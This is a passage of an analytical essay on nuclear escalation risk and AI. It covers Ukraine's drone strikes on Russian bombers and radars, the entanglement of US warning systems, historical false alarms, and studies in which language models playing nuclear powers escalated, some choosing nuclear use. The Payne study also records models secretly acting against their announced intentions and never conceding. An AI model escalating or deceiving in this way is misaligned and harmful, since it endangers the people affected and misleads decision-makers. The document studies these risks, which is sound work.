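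Ukraine also claimed to have hit 34% of Russia's cruise-missile bombers. The effect on Russia's nuclear force was much smaller. Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie, in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, put the strategic nuclear bomber force at roughly 52 Tu-95MS and 13 Tu-160 aircraft. Seven lost Tu-95MS bombers are about 11% of that force. The bombers have 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads. If those 586 were divided evenly among the aircraft, seven bombers would carry about 63, or 2% of Russia's strategic warheads. The warheads presumably survived in storage.

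### What AI did

Human pilots did most of the flying. President Zelensky said each of the 117 drones had its own pilot, according to Newswav's *Kyiv releases new drone footage of Operation ‘Spiderweb’ as more details emerge*, and Maliuk said the SBU's best operators had gathered at a control point. Bondar describes drones with a webcam, a small computer and a modem that sent video over Russia's mobile phone network. Because video and commands arrived with a delay, a free autopilot program called ArduPilot kept each drone level and on course between commands. An autopilot of this kind can do that with fixed rules, without machine learning.

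Some drones may also have flown without a pilot for part of the way. The SBU says they lost their signal and switched to a planned route "using AI", and their warheads went off automatically at the target. The SBU is the only source for this claim, but it is plausible because Janes notes that the software can fly a drone between programmed points. That again would not require machine learning, and the SBU has not explained what the AI added.

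The boldest claim is that the drones recognised the aircraft in their camera images. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, says that Ukraine trained AI for this at an aviation museum in Poltava, which has Soviet bombers on display. *Ukraine Trained AI for Its ‘Spiders Web’ Airfield Drone Attacks* traces an earlier report of such training to a military blogger. Dahlgren and MacKenzie write that the drones "independently located and struck targets", but give no evidence. Bondar thinks that image recognition probably helped the pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks, but says that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. The published footage shows drones hitting those points, but a pilot who had studied the aircraft could have hit them without image recognition.

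The bombers stood in the open at known bases, so Ukraine did not need AI to find them either. Submarines and mobile launchers, by contrast, have to be found before they can be attacked. The hard part was getting short-range drones close enough to the bombers, and human agents did this.

Image recognition could matter more in another attack of this kind. Russia could cut off mobile phone service around its bases, which would stop drones that depend on a distant pilot but not drones that can identify a bomber and steer into it on their own.

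### Two kinds of target

Ukraine had a conventional reason to attack the bombers, since Russia uses them to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann explains in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* that Russia has no separate nuclear and conventional bomber fleets. The crews that fire the conventional Kh-101 missile also train to fire its nuclear version, the Kh-102, and only the missile on board shows which mission an aircraft is flying. Some of the bombers were fueled when the drones hit, so they were probably due to fly within a day.

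The United States separates nuclear and conventional bombers more than Russia does. It has made its B-1Bs unable to carry nuclear weapons, and the B-52s it has converted to conventional use can be identified by small fins on the rear fuselage. An enemy could in principle attack the conventional bombers and spare the nuclear ones. Ukraine could not do this because the Russian bombers attacking it were also nuclear bombers.

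The radars have little conventional use compared with the bombers. If Acton is right, Ukraine gained almost nothing from hitting the Orsk radar, while Russia risked losing part of its warning of a nuclear attack. Hoffmann doubts that Russia expects its bombers to survive a nuclear war, because they are slow to launch and concentrated at a few airfields. Russia relies on submarines and mobile launchers to strike back, so damaging one radar may have been more dangerous than destroying a dozen bombers.

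### Russia's doctrine and its response

In November 2024, between the two sets of attacks, President Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). Three of its conditions for possible nuclear use are relevant to these attacks.

| Condition in the 2024 doctrine | Radar strikes | Spider's Web |
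|---|---|---|
| Actions against critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | A close fit, and the 2020 doctrine had a similar condition | Debatable, since most of the nuclear force was untouched |
| A massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border | Not yet in force | 117 drones, but they took off inside Russia |
| Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territory | No | No |

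Dahlgren and MacKenzie think that Spider's Web met the infrastructure condition. On a strict reading this is doubtful, because Russia could still have retaliated with its missiles and submarines. The wording allows either view, and uncertainty about when Russia would use nuclear weapons is one of the doctrine's stated principles. Even if a condition is met, the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

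The condition on massive launches was new in 2024, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The condition does not specify how many drones count as massive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Russia claimed to have intercepted 660 Ukrainian drones in one night in June 2026, over 12 Russian regions, Crimea and two nearby seas. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after this attack or after Spider's Web, although this one came much closer to meeting the condition because its long-range drones flew in from outside Russia.

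Russia's public response to Spider's Web was muted. The defence ministry admitted that aircraft had caught fire, and Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond. Wan (2026) notes in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* that some Russian military bloggers called for nuclear retaliation but officials did not. Dahlgren and MacKenzie, writing within days of the attack, found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

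The radar strikes had drawn a sharper reaction. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed the United States for failing to prevent the strikes. Dahlgren and MacKenzie attribute the difference to how much Western involvement Russia saw in each attack. Russia said little when Ukraine used its own drones to destroy Tu-22M3 bombers in July and August 2023. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Russia launched a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine.

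The radar strikes fit this explanation less well, because Ukraine used its own drones in those strikes too. Russia may have reacted more strongly to them because the radars matter more to its nuclear force. There are too few cases to distinguish between the two explanations.

Russia has since adapted mainly by moving its bombers. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Irreplaceable Bombers Go Up in Flames* reports that Ukrainian drones put two more Tu-95s out of action at the Engels-2 base in July and August 2026. An open-source count in Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026) placed 39 Tu-95s and 11 Tu-160s at Ukrainka, in Russia's far east, on 11 September. Ukrainka's distance from Ukraine protects them from most drones, but a nuclear-armed attacker could now destroy about 50 bombers at one known airfield.

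*More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed* (Zoria, 2026) cites a count in which only 24 of 55 Tu-95s were still active. But Russia has continued bombing. A raid on 8 September 2026 needed only six bombers, according to *Russia just accidentally crashed its first Tu-95 bomber in 11 years* (Axe, 2026).

### How much Russia's restraint proves

Ukraine has hit Russian bombers and radars repeatedly over three years, and Russia has responded with conventional weapons and threats. An optimist could take this as evidence that nuclear thresholds are sturdy. It does at least show that meeting the conditions in Russia's doctrine does not automatically trigger nuclear use.

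It says much less about the size of the risk. Take seven of these attacks: two on bombers in 2023, two on radars in 2024, Spider's Web, and two at Engels-2 in 2026. If each had an independent probability *p* of provoking nuclear use, the chance that all seven would pass without it is

$$(1-p)^7$$

At 5% per attack, that chance is 70%, so such a record would be unsurprising even if every attack had carried an alarming risk. At 35% per attack, such a record would still occur about one time in 20. The attacks were also not really independent, since the same president decided how to respond to each in the same war.

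Restraint can also invite further attacks. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the most significant thing about Spider's Web is that it happened at all, because Russia had long warned that it might respond to a conventional attack on its strategic forces with nuclear weapons. If Ukraine concludes that such warnings are empty, it may choose more sensitive targets without knowing where Russia's real threshold lies. Hoffmann gives the example of a missile submarine under repair in port. Destroying one would damage the force Russia relies on for retaliation, and he expects Russia would see this as crossing a significant threshold.

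The identity of the attacker matters at least as much. Ukraine cannot follow a drone raid with a nuclear strike, so Russia could lose a radar or some bombers to it without fearing that a disarming attack was minutes away. Russian leaders would have had much more reason to fear such an attack if American drones had hit the same radars. Russia's nuclear doctrine blurs this difference by treating aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. Ukraine reportedly told no one about Spider's Web beforehand, including the United States, so Russia had to judge for itself whether the West had been involved.

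## Warning satellites and command networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

Russia could lose a warning radar to Ukrainian drones without expecting a nuclear strike minutes later. In a war between the United States and Russia or China, both sides would have conventional reasons to attack the other's satellites, radars and communication links, but the side attacked could not rule out that a nuclear strike would follow. The United States is the best case to study because it publishes the most about its command system.

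### How a launch report reaches the president

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows a launch report from the first sensor to the president. Infrared satellites usually detect the missile first. If it is heading for North America, long-range radars in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts and California then look for it. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, judge whether the sensors have detected a real attack. The Pentagon's command centre connects the president with the defence secretary, the most senior general and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

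Officials discuss a possible attack in a series of conferences. In an early one, they assess the warning data. If the signs of an attack grow stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and review the possible responses. If the president orders retaliation, he proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, and officials in a last conference oversee the transmission of a short encrypted order to the forces. During the Cold War, the United States kept the warning command separate from the command that would fire the weapons, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

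Conventional forces and missile defences use most of the same equipment.

| Part of the chain | Nuclear job | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | First sign of an attack | Warn of conventional missiles and alert missile defences |
| Long-range warning radars | Confirm the attack and track it | Missile defence |
| Radars on warships and at regional bases | Extra tracking data | Mainly missile defence |
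| Pentagon command centre | Connects the president and sends the order | Manages conventional forces |
| Protected communication satellites | Carry the order | Mostly conventional messages |
| GPS satellites | Carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Navigation |

*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) argues that the American nuclear command system is becoming more dependent on equipment it shares with conventional forces. It also argues that cost cutting since the Cold War has left the system with fewer backups, so losing one shared satellite now harms the nuclear mission more than it once did.

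John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the large infrared satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is adding many smaller ones in several orbits, which would make it harder for an enemy to destroy them all. But Hays points out that the large satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, while many of the newer systems that may supply data for the same warnings have not. He asks how much weight officers should give to the newer systems' lower-quality data. AI would probably do some of that weighing, because there will be too many sensors for people to compare by hand.

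### The joint command network

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, so that one service can quickly send data on a target to another service's weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its three functions as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI's role is mainly in "make sense", where software organises and analyses the incoming data. The fourth of the five lines of effort in the 2022 JADC2 strategy is to integrate nuclear command with the network.

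A modest form of integration would let nuclear and conventional commanders exchange messages and see compatible maps, which would mostly add ways for a message to get through. A deeper form would run missile warnings and conventional battle reports through the same AI models, which would give both groups of commanders the same blind spots. Public descriptions do not make clear which form the Pentagon intends.

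The programme is now called CJADC2, with the added C standing for "combined" because it includes allies. Progress has been slow. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment and measure progress. In January 2026 Hays described CJADC2 as focused on conventional operations, but he considered its automated threat detection and data sharing directly relevant to nuclear command. The air force's part of the programme had no formal role in nuclear operations. The link to nuclear command therefore remains a stated aim, and there is no public sign that it is working.

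### Documented, planned and conjectured uses of AI

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Automated rules that sort radar echoes and heat signals | In service since the cold war |
| AI in the cyber defence of nuclear command | Work under way in 2026 |
| Machine learning to reject false missile tracks | Northrop Grumman was developing it for the Space Force in 2024 |
| AI that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data on missile threats | The Pentagon asked companies for proposals by 24 September 2026 |
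| AI that divides tracking work among American and allied radars | Planned under CJADC2 |
| AI that models an enemy's reactions for leaders during a nuclear crisis | Conjecture |
| AI that reroutes nuclear communications during an attack | Conjecture |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's warning systems as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the sensor data. Northrop Grumman's software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. The task is narrow, and there are many examples to learn from because countries often test missiles and launch rockets.

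The September 2026 request is much broader. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and secret intelligence reports, and display the result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. Each alert would include a confidence score and list the sources of its data. The software could send alerts to an analyst or straight to other machines for "automated workflows". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which incoming missiles to target with their few interceptors. The request doesn't mention nuclear command, but the warning radars serve both missions, so conclusions drawn from their data could easily reach nuclear commanders.

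Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though they mention that work on cybersecurity for nuclear command had continued. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, had gone further and written that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. But in March 2025 the head of Strategic Command told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Shanahan's statement is consistent with this only if "directly" excludes software that advises people.

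Shanahan, a retired American general, worries more about AI in the systems around nuclear command than about AI in nuclear command itself. The American air force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and far more conventional networks and sensors feed into them or could. A president might therefore make a nuclear decision without knowing that AI had shaped the intelligence behind it. Scharre and Depp's judgement does little to address this concern, because the Pentagon has prioritised the intelligence and planning tools that worry Shanahan.

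### False alarms at Thule and Moscow

On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large missile attack after detecting the moon rising over Norway. A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return, which is about 0.03 seconds for a missile 5,000 kilometres away and 2.6 seconds for the moon. The radar had sent more pulses by the time the moon's echo arrived, so the computer matched the echo to a later pulse and placed the object much too close. Officers at NORAD doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

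In September 1983, the Soviet Oko system reported one American missile and then four more. It had probably misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines. Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the attack.

To put Petrov's reasoning in numbers, suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, while half of all system faults would look like that. Seeing five missiles would then multiply the odds of a fault, relative to an attack, by 50. Petrov could reach this conclusion by considering what a sensible attacker would do, without knowing anything about satellites.

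Two American false alarms exposed a different weakness, in the computers between the sensors and the commanders. In 1979 somebody mistakenly ran a training tape that made NORAD's computers show signs of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip did much the same. The sensors had worked properly, and officers could contact the satellite and radar stations directly and learn that they had detected nothing. These alarms prompted the Pentagon's guidance on checking satellite warnings against radar. AI that merges sensor data would also be between the sensors and the commanders, so commanders would still need a way to see the original readings.

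The officers at Thule and Moscow all used facts their machines lacked. This is good evidence for keeping people in the chain, but it is not much of a guide to how well people would do with modern AI. A modern system could easily include the moon's position and a foreign leader's travel plans. It would also make subtler errors. Petrov had a crude alarm with an implausible number of missiles. A system trained on realistic attack plans might produce a false alarm with a plausible number of missiles, matching intelligence reports, and a 97% confidence score, giving Petrov less reason for suspicion. People's tendency to accept a machine's output adds to the problem.

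The two men are also famous because they were right. An officer who distrusts every strange warning would have done just as well in 1960 and 1983, but would fail badly in a real attack.

### Missed attacks and China's warning system

Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but raises the chance of missing an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and each miss 1% of real attacks, independently of each other.

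| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report an attack | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| One sensor is enough | 1 day in 500 | 0.01% |

The United States can accept the stricter rule because most of its submarines at sea would survive an attack that it missed. The rule also assumes that a radar covers the direction of the attack. The United States has closed south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and in 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that partly orbits the earth and so could approach from the south. American satellites would probably detect the launch, but radar might confirm it late or not at all. AI might make the satellites' report more reliable, but infrared satellites running the same software could all make the same error, and they would still provide only one kind of evidence.

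China has more reason than the United States to fear missing an attack because its missile submarines are fewer and less secure. Kroenig and Massa wrote in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021) that China lacked an early-warning system robust enough to support quick decisions under attack. Acton thought in 2019 that China was considering launch on warning, probably as a temporary step in a crisis, and was developing the technology for it. The pressure towards automation that Su and colleagues describe therefore fits China's position better than America's.

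How sensitive a Chinese warning system should be depends on the response its alarm triggers. Moving launchers into tunnels takes little effort and is easy to reverse. If a needless move does a hundredth of the harm that China would suffer by being caught unprepared, moving is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. Firing missiles on a 1% chance would, 99 times out of 100, start the nuclear war that the system exists to prevent. An AI system tuned to miss almost no attacks could therefore be useful for protecting the force but disastrous for deciding whether to launch. One system would probably serve both purposes, and the officers who receive an alarm may not know which purpose its threshold suits.

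### One error that reaches everyone

Shanahan warns that when several AI models pass information to one another, a small mistake in one can grow as it spreads. Such a mistake can spread further when conventional and nuclear commanders share data.

In a hypothetical war, a model labels a convoy of Chinese fuel lorries as mobile missile launchers. The conventional headquarters adds the launchers to its map. The nuclear warning staff receives a report that China is dispersing its missiles, and an intelligence agency's software, which uses the same map, raises its estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack. A general now has three reports that seem to support one another, though all of them result from the same labelling error.

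The effect on false alarms can be large even if the shared model is very good. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, independently, both will do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. Suppose that one AI model now interprets the data from both, and wrongly finds an attack on one day in 10,000. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the sensors' daily rates and *c* is the model's, the rate of false alarms that appear to have two sources is roughly

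$$f_1 f_2 + c$$

That comes to about one error every 27 years, nearly all caused by the model. Although the model makes a tenth as many errors as either sensor, it raises the combined system's error rate a hundredfold because its errors appear in both sources at once.

A bad record in a database can do the same damage as a bad model. Agahi cites the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. A human planner working from the same intelligence might have made the same mistake. AI's speed adds risk because software can send a wrong entry to many users before anyone has looked at it. An enemy could also cause such an error deliberately by corrupting the training data or deceiving the sensors.

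The Pentagon's September request requires a record of where each piece of data came from. Such a record would help the general in the example see that the three reports had one origin. It would help less if all three reports relied on the same faulty model, so some writers want to keep parts of the nuclear system separate.

### Time and cross-checks

Supporters of AI in early warning say it would give leaders more time. Hays thinks clearer and more certain warning data could allow longer discussions among more people. Faster computing would add little time, since cutting processing by even ten seconds would add only about 1% to the 14 minutes that the president has in Fetter and Sankaran's North Dakota case.

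Officials could gain more time by settling doubts sooner. If they would otherwise spend six of the 14 minutes arguing about whether the data were real, a trustworthy one-minute analysis would leave them five more minutes to consider what to do. They would gain nothing if they then spent six minutes arguing about whether to trust the analysis. Armed forces may also use any time they save to plan for a quicker response, and Hays himself warns that faster systems could shrink the time for deliberation.

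If a missile's flight takes 30 minutes, radar confirms the attack about seven minutes after launch. Letting AI confirm the attack from satellite data alone might give the president five or six more minutes, but the president would then be acting on one kind of evidence.

Better cross-checking is the stronger benefit. Agahi suggests that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles and spot unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. Such software might have caught the faulty chip of 1980. The comparison would work less well for a new type of missile, whose heat pattern is not on record. The software could also only help establish whether a missile has taken off, because deciding whether it is part of an attack requires political judgement. The best use of AI here is probably to rule out faults early, before anybody wakes the president, while keeping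 the satellite and radar reports separate.

### When a shared system comes under attack

The failures described so far could all happen in peacetime. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, considers a conventional war in which the warning system works properly until someone attacks it. China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack the American system, since the shared satellites and radars would help American forces shoot down their conventional missiles. Acton calls this an incidental attack, since the damage to the nuclear mission is a side effect. The United States might do the same to Russia. Acton thinks NATO has so few troops in the Baltic states that it would probably strike command posts deep inside Russia to slow an invasion while reinforcements arrived.

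He describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear escalation.

| Mechanism | What the leaders under attack fear |
|---|---|
| Crisis instability | That they will lose their nuclear forces unless they use them |
| Misinterpreted warning | That the enemy has blinded them in order to launch a nuclear attack |
| Damage-limitation window | That they will soon be unable to find and destroy enemy nuclear weapons |

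The last two can affect a country whose own forces are safe. American leaders might know that their submarines would survive and still take the loss of several warning satellites as a sign that a nuclear attack was near. They might also worry that waiting would leave them without the sensors and links needed to limit the damage. Acton later added a preface saying that he does not think the United States could disarm Russia or China. He argues that it still plans for such operations, and that political leaders may not realise how badly the operations would work.

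New conventional weapons could bring more nuclear warning systems into conventional war. Acton wrote in 2019 that Russian and Chinese warning satellites had perhaps played no part in conventional war until then. Long-range hypersonic gliders would change this, because satellites are the best way to detect their launch. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, it would have a new reason to attack the satellites that warn Russia and China of nuclear strikes. Acton also thought that Fylingdales, in England, was then the only large American warning radar likely to matter much against conventional missiles, but that longer-range missiles would make others important too.

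AI could have the same effect without any new missile. If software extracts better tracks from an old warning satellite's data, the satellite becomes more useful to conventional missile defences and therefore a more attractive target. Its owner would see the improvement as defensive.

Cyberattacks are harder to interpret than explosions, and Acton fears that a government could mistake spying for the start of an attack. AI is likely to help with part of this problem, because it can watch far more network traffic than people can and may remove an intruder before any damage occurs. The Pentagon's research agency has worked on software that defends networks without waiting for instructions. But better detection also means more alarms in a crisis, and officials still wouldn't know each intruder's purpose. Hays also lists automatic rerouting of messages as a medium risk, because it could accidentally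 bypass an important part of the decision chain.

### The case against Acton

Kroenig and Massa, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, reject the idea that entanglement is a serious route to nuclear war. They think the theory depends on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. A government whose launchers are under attack can negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or hide its missiles in tunnels. Nearly all of these options are better than firing nuclear weapons at a country that can absorb the attack and retaliate.

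The expected-loss rule from the discussion of first strikes supports them. Firing first would make sense for a state with a 1% chance of disarming the United States only if it were more than 99% sure that an American nuclear attack was coming. They argue that a small warning shot would not help much either, because it frightens the enemy only if more weapons can follow, and a state about to lose its arsenal cannot credibly threaten to fire more.

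They also doubt that a government would have time to retaliate before a bomber arrived. A bomber detected 100 kilometres away and flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour arrives in six minutes, during which the government would have to identify it, inform its leaders, decide, send the order and launch. If the bomber then dropped conventional bombs or turned away, the government could stop any retaliation still in preparation. They see stabilising effects too, because China's many DF-21 and DF-26 missiles, some of which can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, give an attacker more targets to find and so make a disarming strike harder. Finally, they argue that nuclear-armed states have used dual-role weapons, or threatened to, for decades, in the cold war, the 1991 Gulf war and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and none has responded with a nuclear attack.

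This is a strong reply to the claim that a leader would calmly choose to start a nuclear war because some launchers were in danger. It is weaker against Acton's other two mechanisms. American leaders who misread an attack on their satellites would be mistaken about what the enemy was about to do, rather than choosing between using and losing their weapons. In terms of the rule, the loss of warning raises their estimate of the likelihood of an attack, and a false belief in damage limitation raises what they expect to gain by striking first. Both estimates could be badly wrong at the same time.

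Much of the case also concerns missiles and bombers, and some of it doesn't apply to command systems. A dual-role missile adds a target to the attacker's list, but a dual-role satellite would be in orbit anyway, and its conventional work only gives the enemy another reason to destroy it. The six-minute example doesn't fit well either, since attacks on satellites and radars could go on for days while leaders looked for a pattern in them.

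The historical record deserves some weight, but none of Kroenig and Massa's cases included one nuclear power destroying another's warning satellites. They accept that an endangered state might put its forces on alert or let local commanders decide on a launch, and that this could plausibly cause an accident. They treat this risk as a side issue, but it may be the main issue for a study of AI, because an error by a sensor or a model is most dangerous when forces are already on alert and fewer people have to agree to a launch.

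### Missiles that carry either warhead in China and South Asia

China's DF-26 can reach American bases in the western Pacific with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton on the danger that American forces hunting conventional DF-26s might destroy nuclear ones by mistake. AI could make this more likely by making the hunt faster and more successful. It could reduce the danger only if it could tell nuclear DF-26s from conventional ones, perhaps from clues such as each unit's guards or storage sites. China would then have to choose between making those clues clearer, to protect its nuclear missiles from a mistaken attack, and hiding them, to protect the missiles from a deliberate one.

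India and Pakistan face the same ambiguity with much less time. The BrahMos missiles India fired in May 2025 flew at roughly one kilometre a second, a speed that covers 200 kilometres in a little over three minutes. The two countries are too close together to get longer warning. AI could estimate within seconds where a missile will land, but not whether it carries a conventional or nuclear warhead.

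The 2025 exchange fits Kroenig and Massa's argument in one respect, since Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. If its leaders really had less than a minute to judge the missile aimed at Nur Khan, they only had time to wait for it to land. Waiting was also the safest choice, because a single missile was unlikely to disarm them.

A government that has been through this may not want to wait next time. It could give local commanders authority to launch, or connect its warning software more closely to its missiles, so that it could respond in time. According to Kroenig and Massa, in 2021 no nuclear-armed state planned to manage its nuclear forces this way. If Pakistan or India did so, the short flight time would become a reason to act on the first alarm instead of waiting.

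## Experiments on AI advice in nuclear crises

A decision-support system can affect a nuclear decision by changing what officers and leaders believe about a war, even if it isn't connected to a nuclear weapon. SIPRI calls the three functions of these systems descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. In a hypothetical war with China, an American headquarters might use AI for all three while planning conventional strikes.

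| Function | Example of an output | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A map with 12 Chinese missile launchers leaving a garrison | The map does not show which warheads the missiles carry |
| Predictive | A 70% chance that the launchers will fire within six hours | The figure infers intentions from movements |
| Prescriptive | A recommendation to strike the launchers now | The list of options may leave out waiting |

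None of these outputs mentions nuclear weapons. But if some of the launchers carry nuclear missiles, a commander who accepts the advice will attack part of China's nuclear force without meaning to.

Descriptive systems are already in wide use. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff also means that about a hundredth as many people are available to notice errors, such as a wrong symbol on the map.

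SIPRI expects predictive systems to do well when physics determines the answer, as with a missile's point of impact, and badly when they must infer an enemy's intentions. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reports a small test in which several language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answered questions about the conflict in Iran. The models sensibly rated nuclear threats as much more likely than nuclear use. But many of them gave too little weight to Iran's existing commitments when judging whether it would formally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it has promised not to build nuclear weapons. In a nuclear crisis, underestimating how much an enemy's commitments restrain it would add to the pressure to strike first.

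Most of the experiments concern recommendations, or decisions that a model makes by itself.

### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single language model play all eight nations in an imaginary world for 14 simulated days in each run. Each day, each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

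They sorted the actions into six levels of severity, from de-escalation (*x* = 1) to nuclear attack (*x* = 6), and gave each action a score of

$$2^x - 4$$

A de-escalating action scores −2, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60. A nation's daily score is the sum of the scores for all its actions. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

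These scores can be misleading because a model can get a high one through many small provocations. In the same scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent action, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 even though it sometimes used force and occasionally nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, so its minor ones added up to a higher score.

GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. One of its explanations for a nuclear attack read "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.2% of their actions or less, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them.

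Developers have replaced all five models several times since, so the rates are out of date. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4 is still relevant because it suggests that a model's later training can affect its behaviour in a crisis more than the text it first learned from does.

### Payne's crisis games

Newer models were not more restrained, at least in a game that put them under more pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

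In every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents, in which the game, with a small probability, replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one. The opponent could not tell that this had happened.

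| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting a game against itself as two, so the bottom row represents only three cases of all-out war. Two were GPT-5.2's. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third case. GPT-5.2's 14% is therefore partly a result of the rule, though the rule could produce all-out war only because the model had already escalated so far.

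GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. With deadlines, its share of wins against other models rose from zero to 75%. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario. Some scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, would encourage escalation even without a deadline. A player that is losing on the last turn of a game also has little to lose by escalating, while a real leader would have to live with the consequences.

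No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to yield, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that every match in the game produced a winner, and a player trying to win has little use for a compromise that would leave both sides safe.

The forecasts are useful evidence about prediction, though only one of the two misses Payne describes was a clear failure. In both games, Payne says Gemini expected restraint from GPT-5.2 just before a nuclear attack. In one, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation and was badly wrong, because GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. In the other, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, which was close to the final warning GPT-5.2 had chosen before the accident rule changed it. The clear failure resembles the problem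 of software trained on peacetime exercises, because Gemini had learned from 18 turns of restraint before GPT-5.2 abandoned it.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' answers depend on chance and on the wording of a question, which a handful of games cannot show. The team, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping other states from acquiring them. They turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences to the text. Eight models from American and Chinese developers each answered every question five times, giving 380,560 responses.

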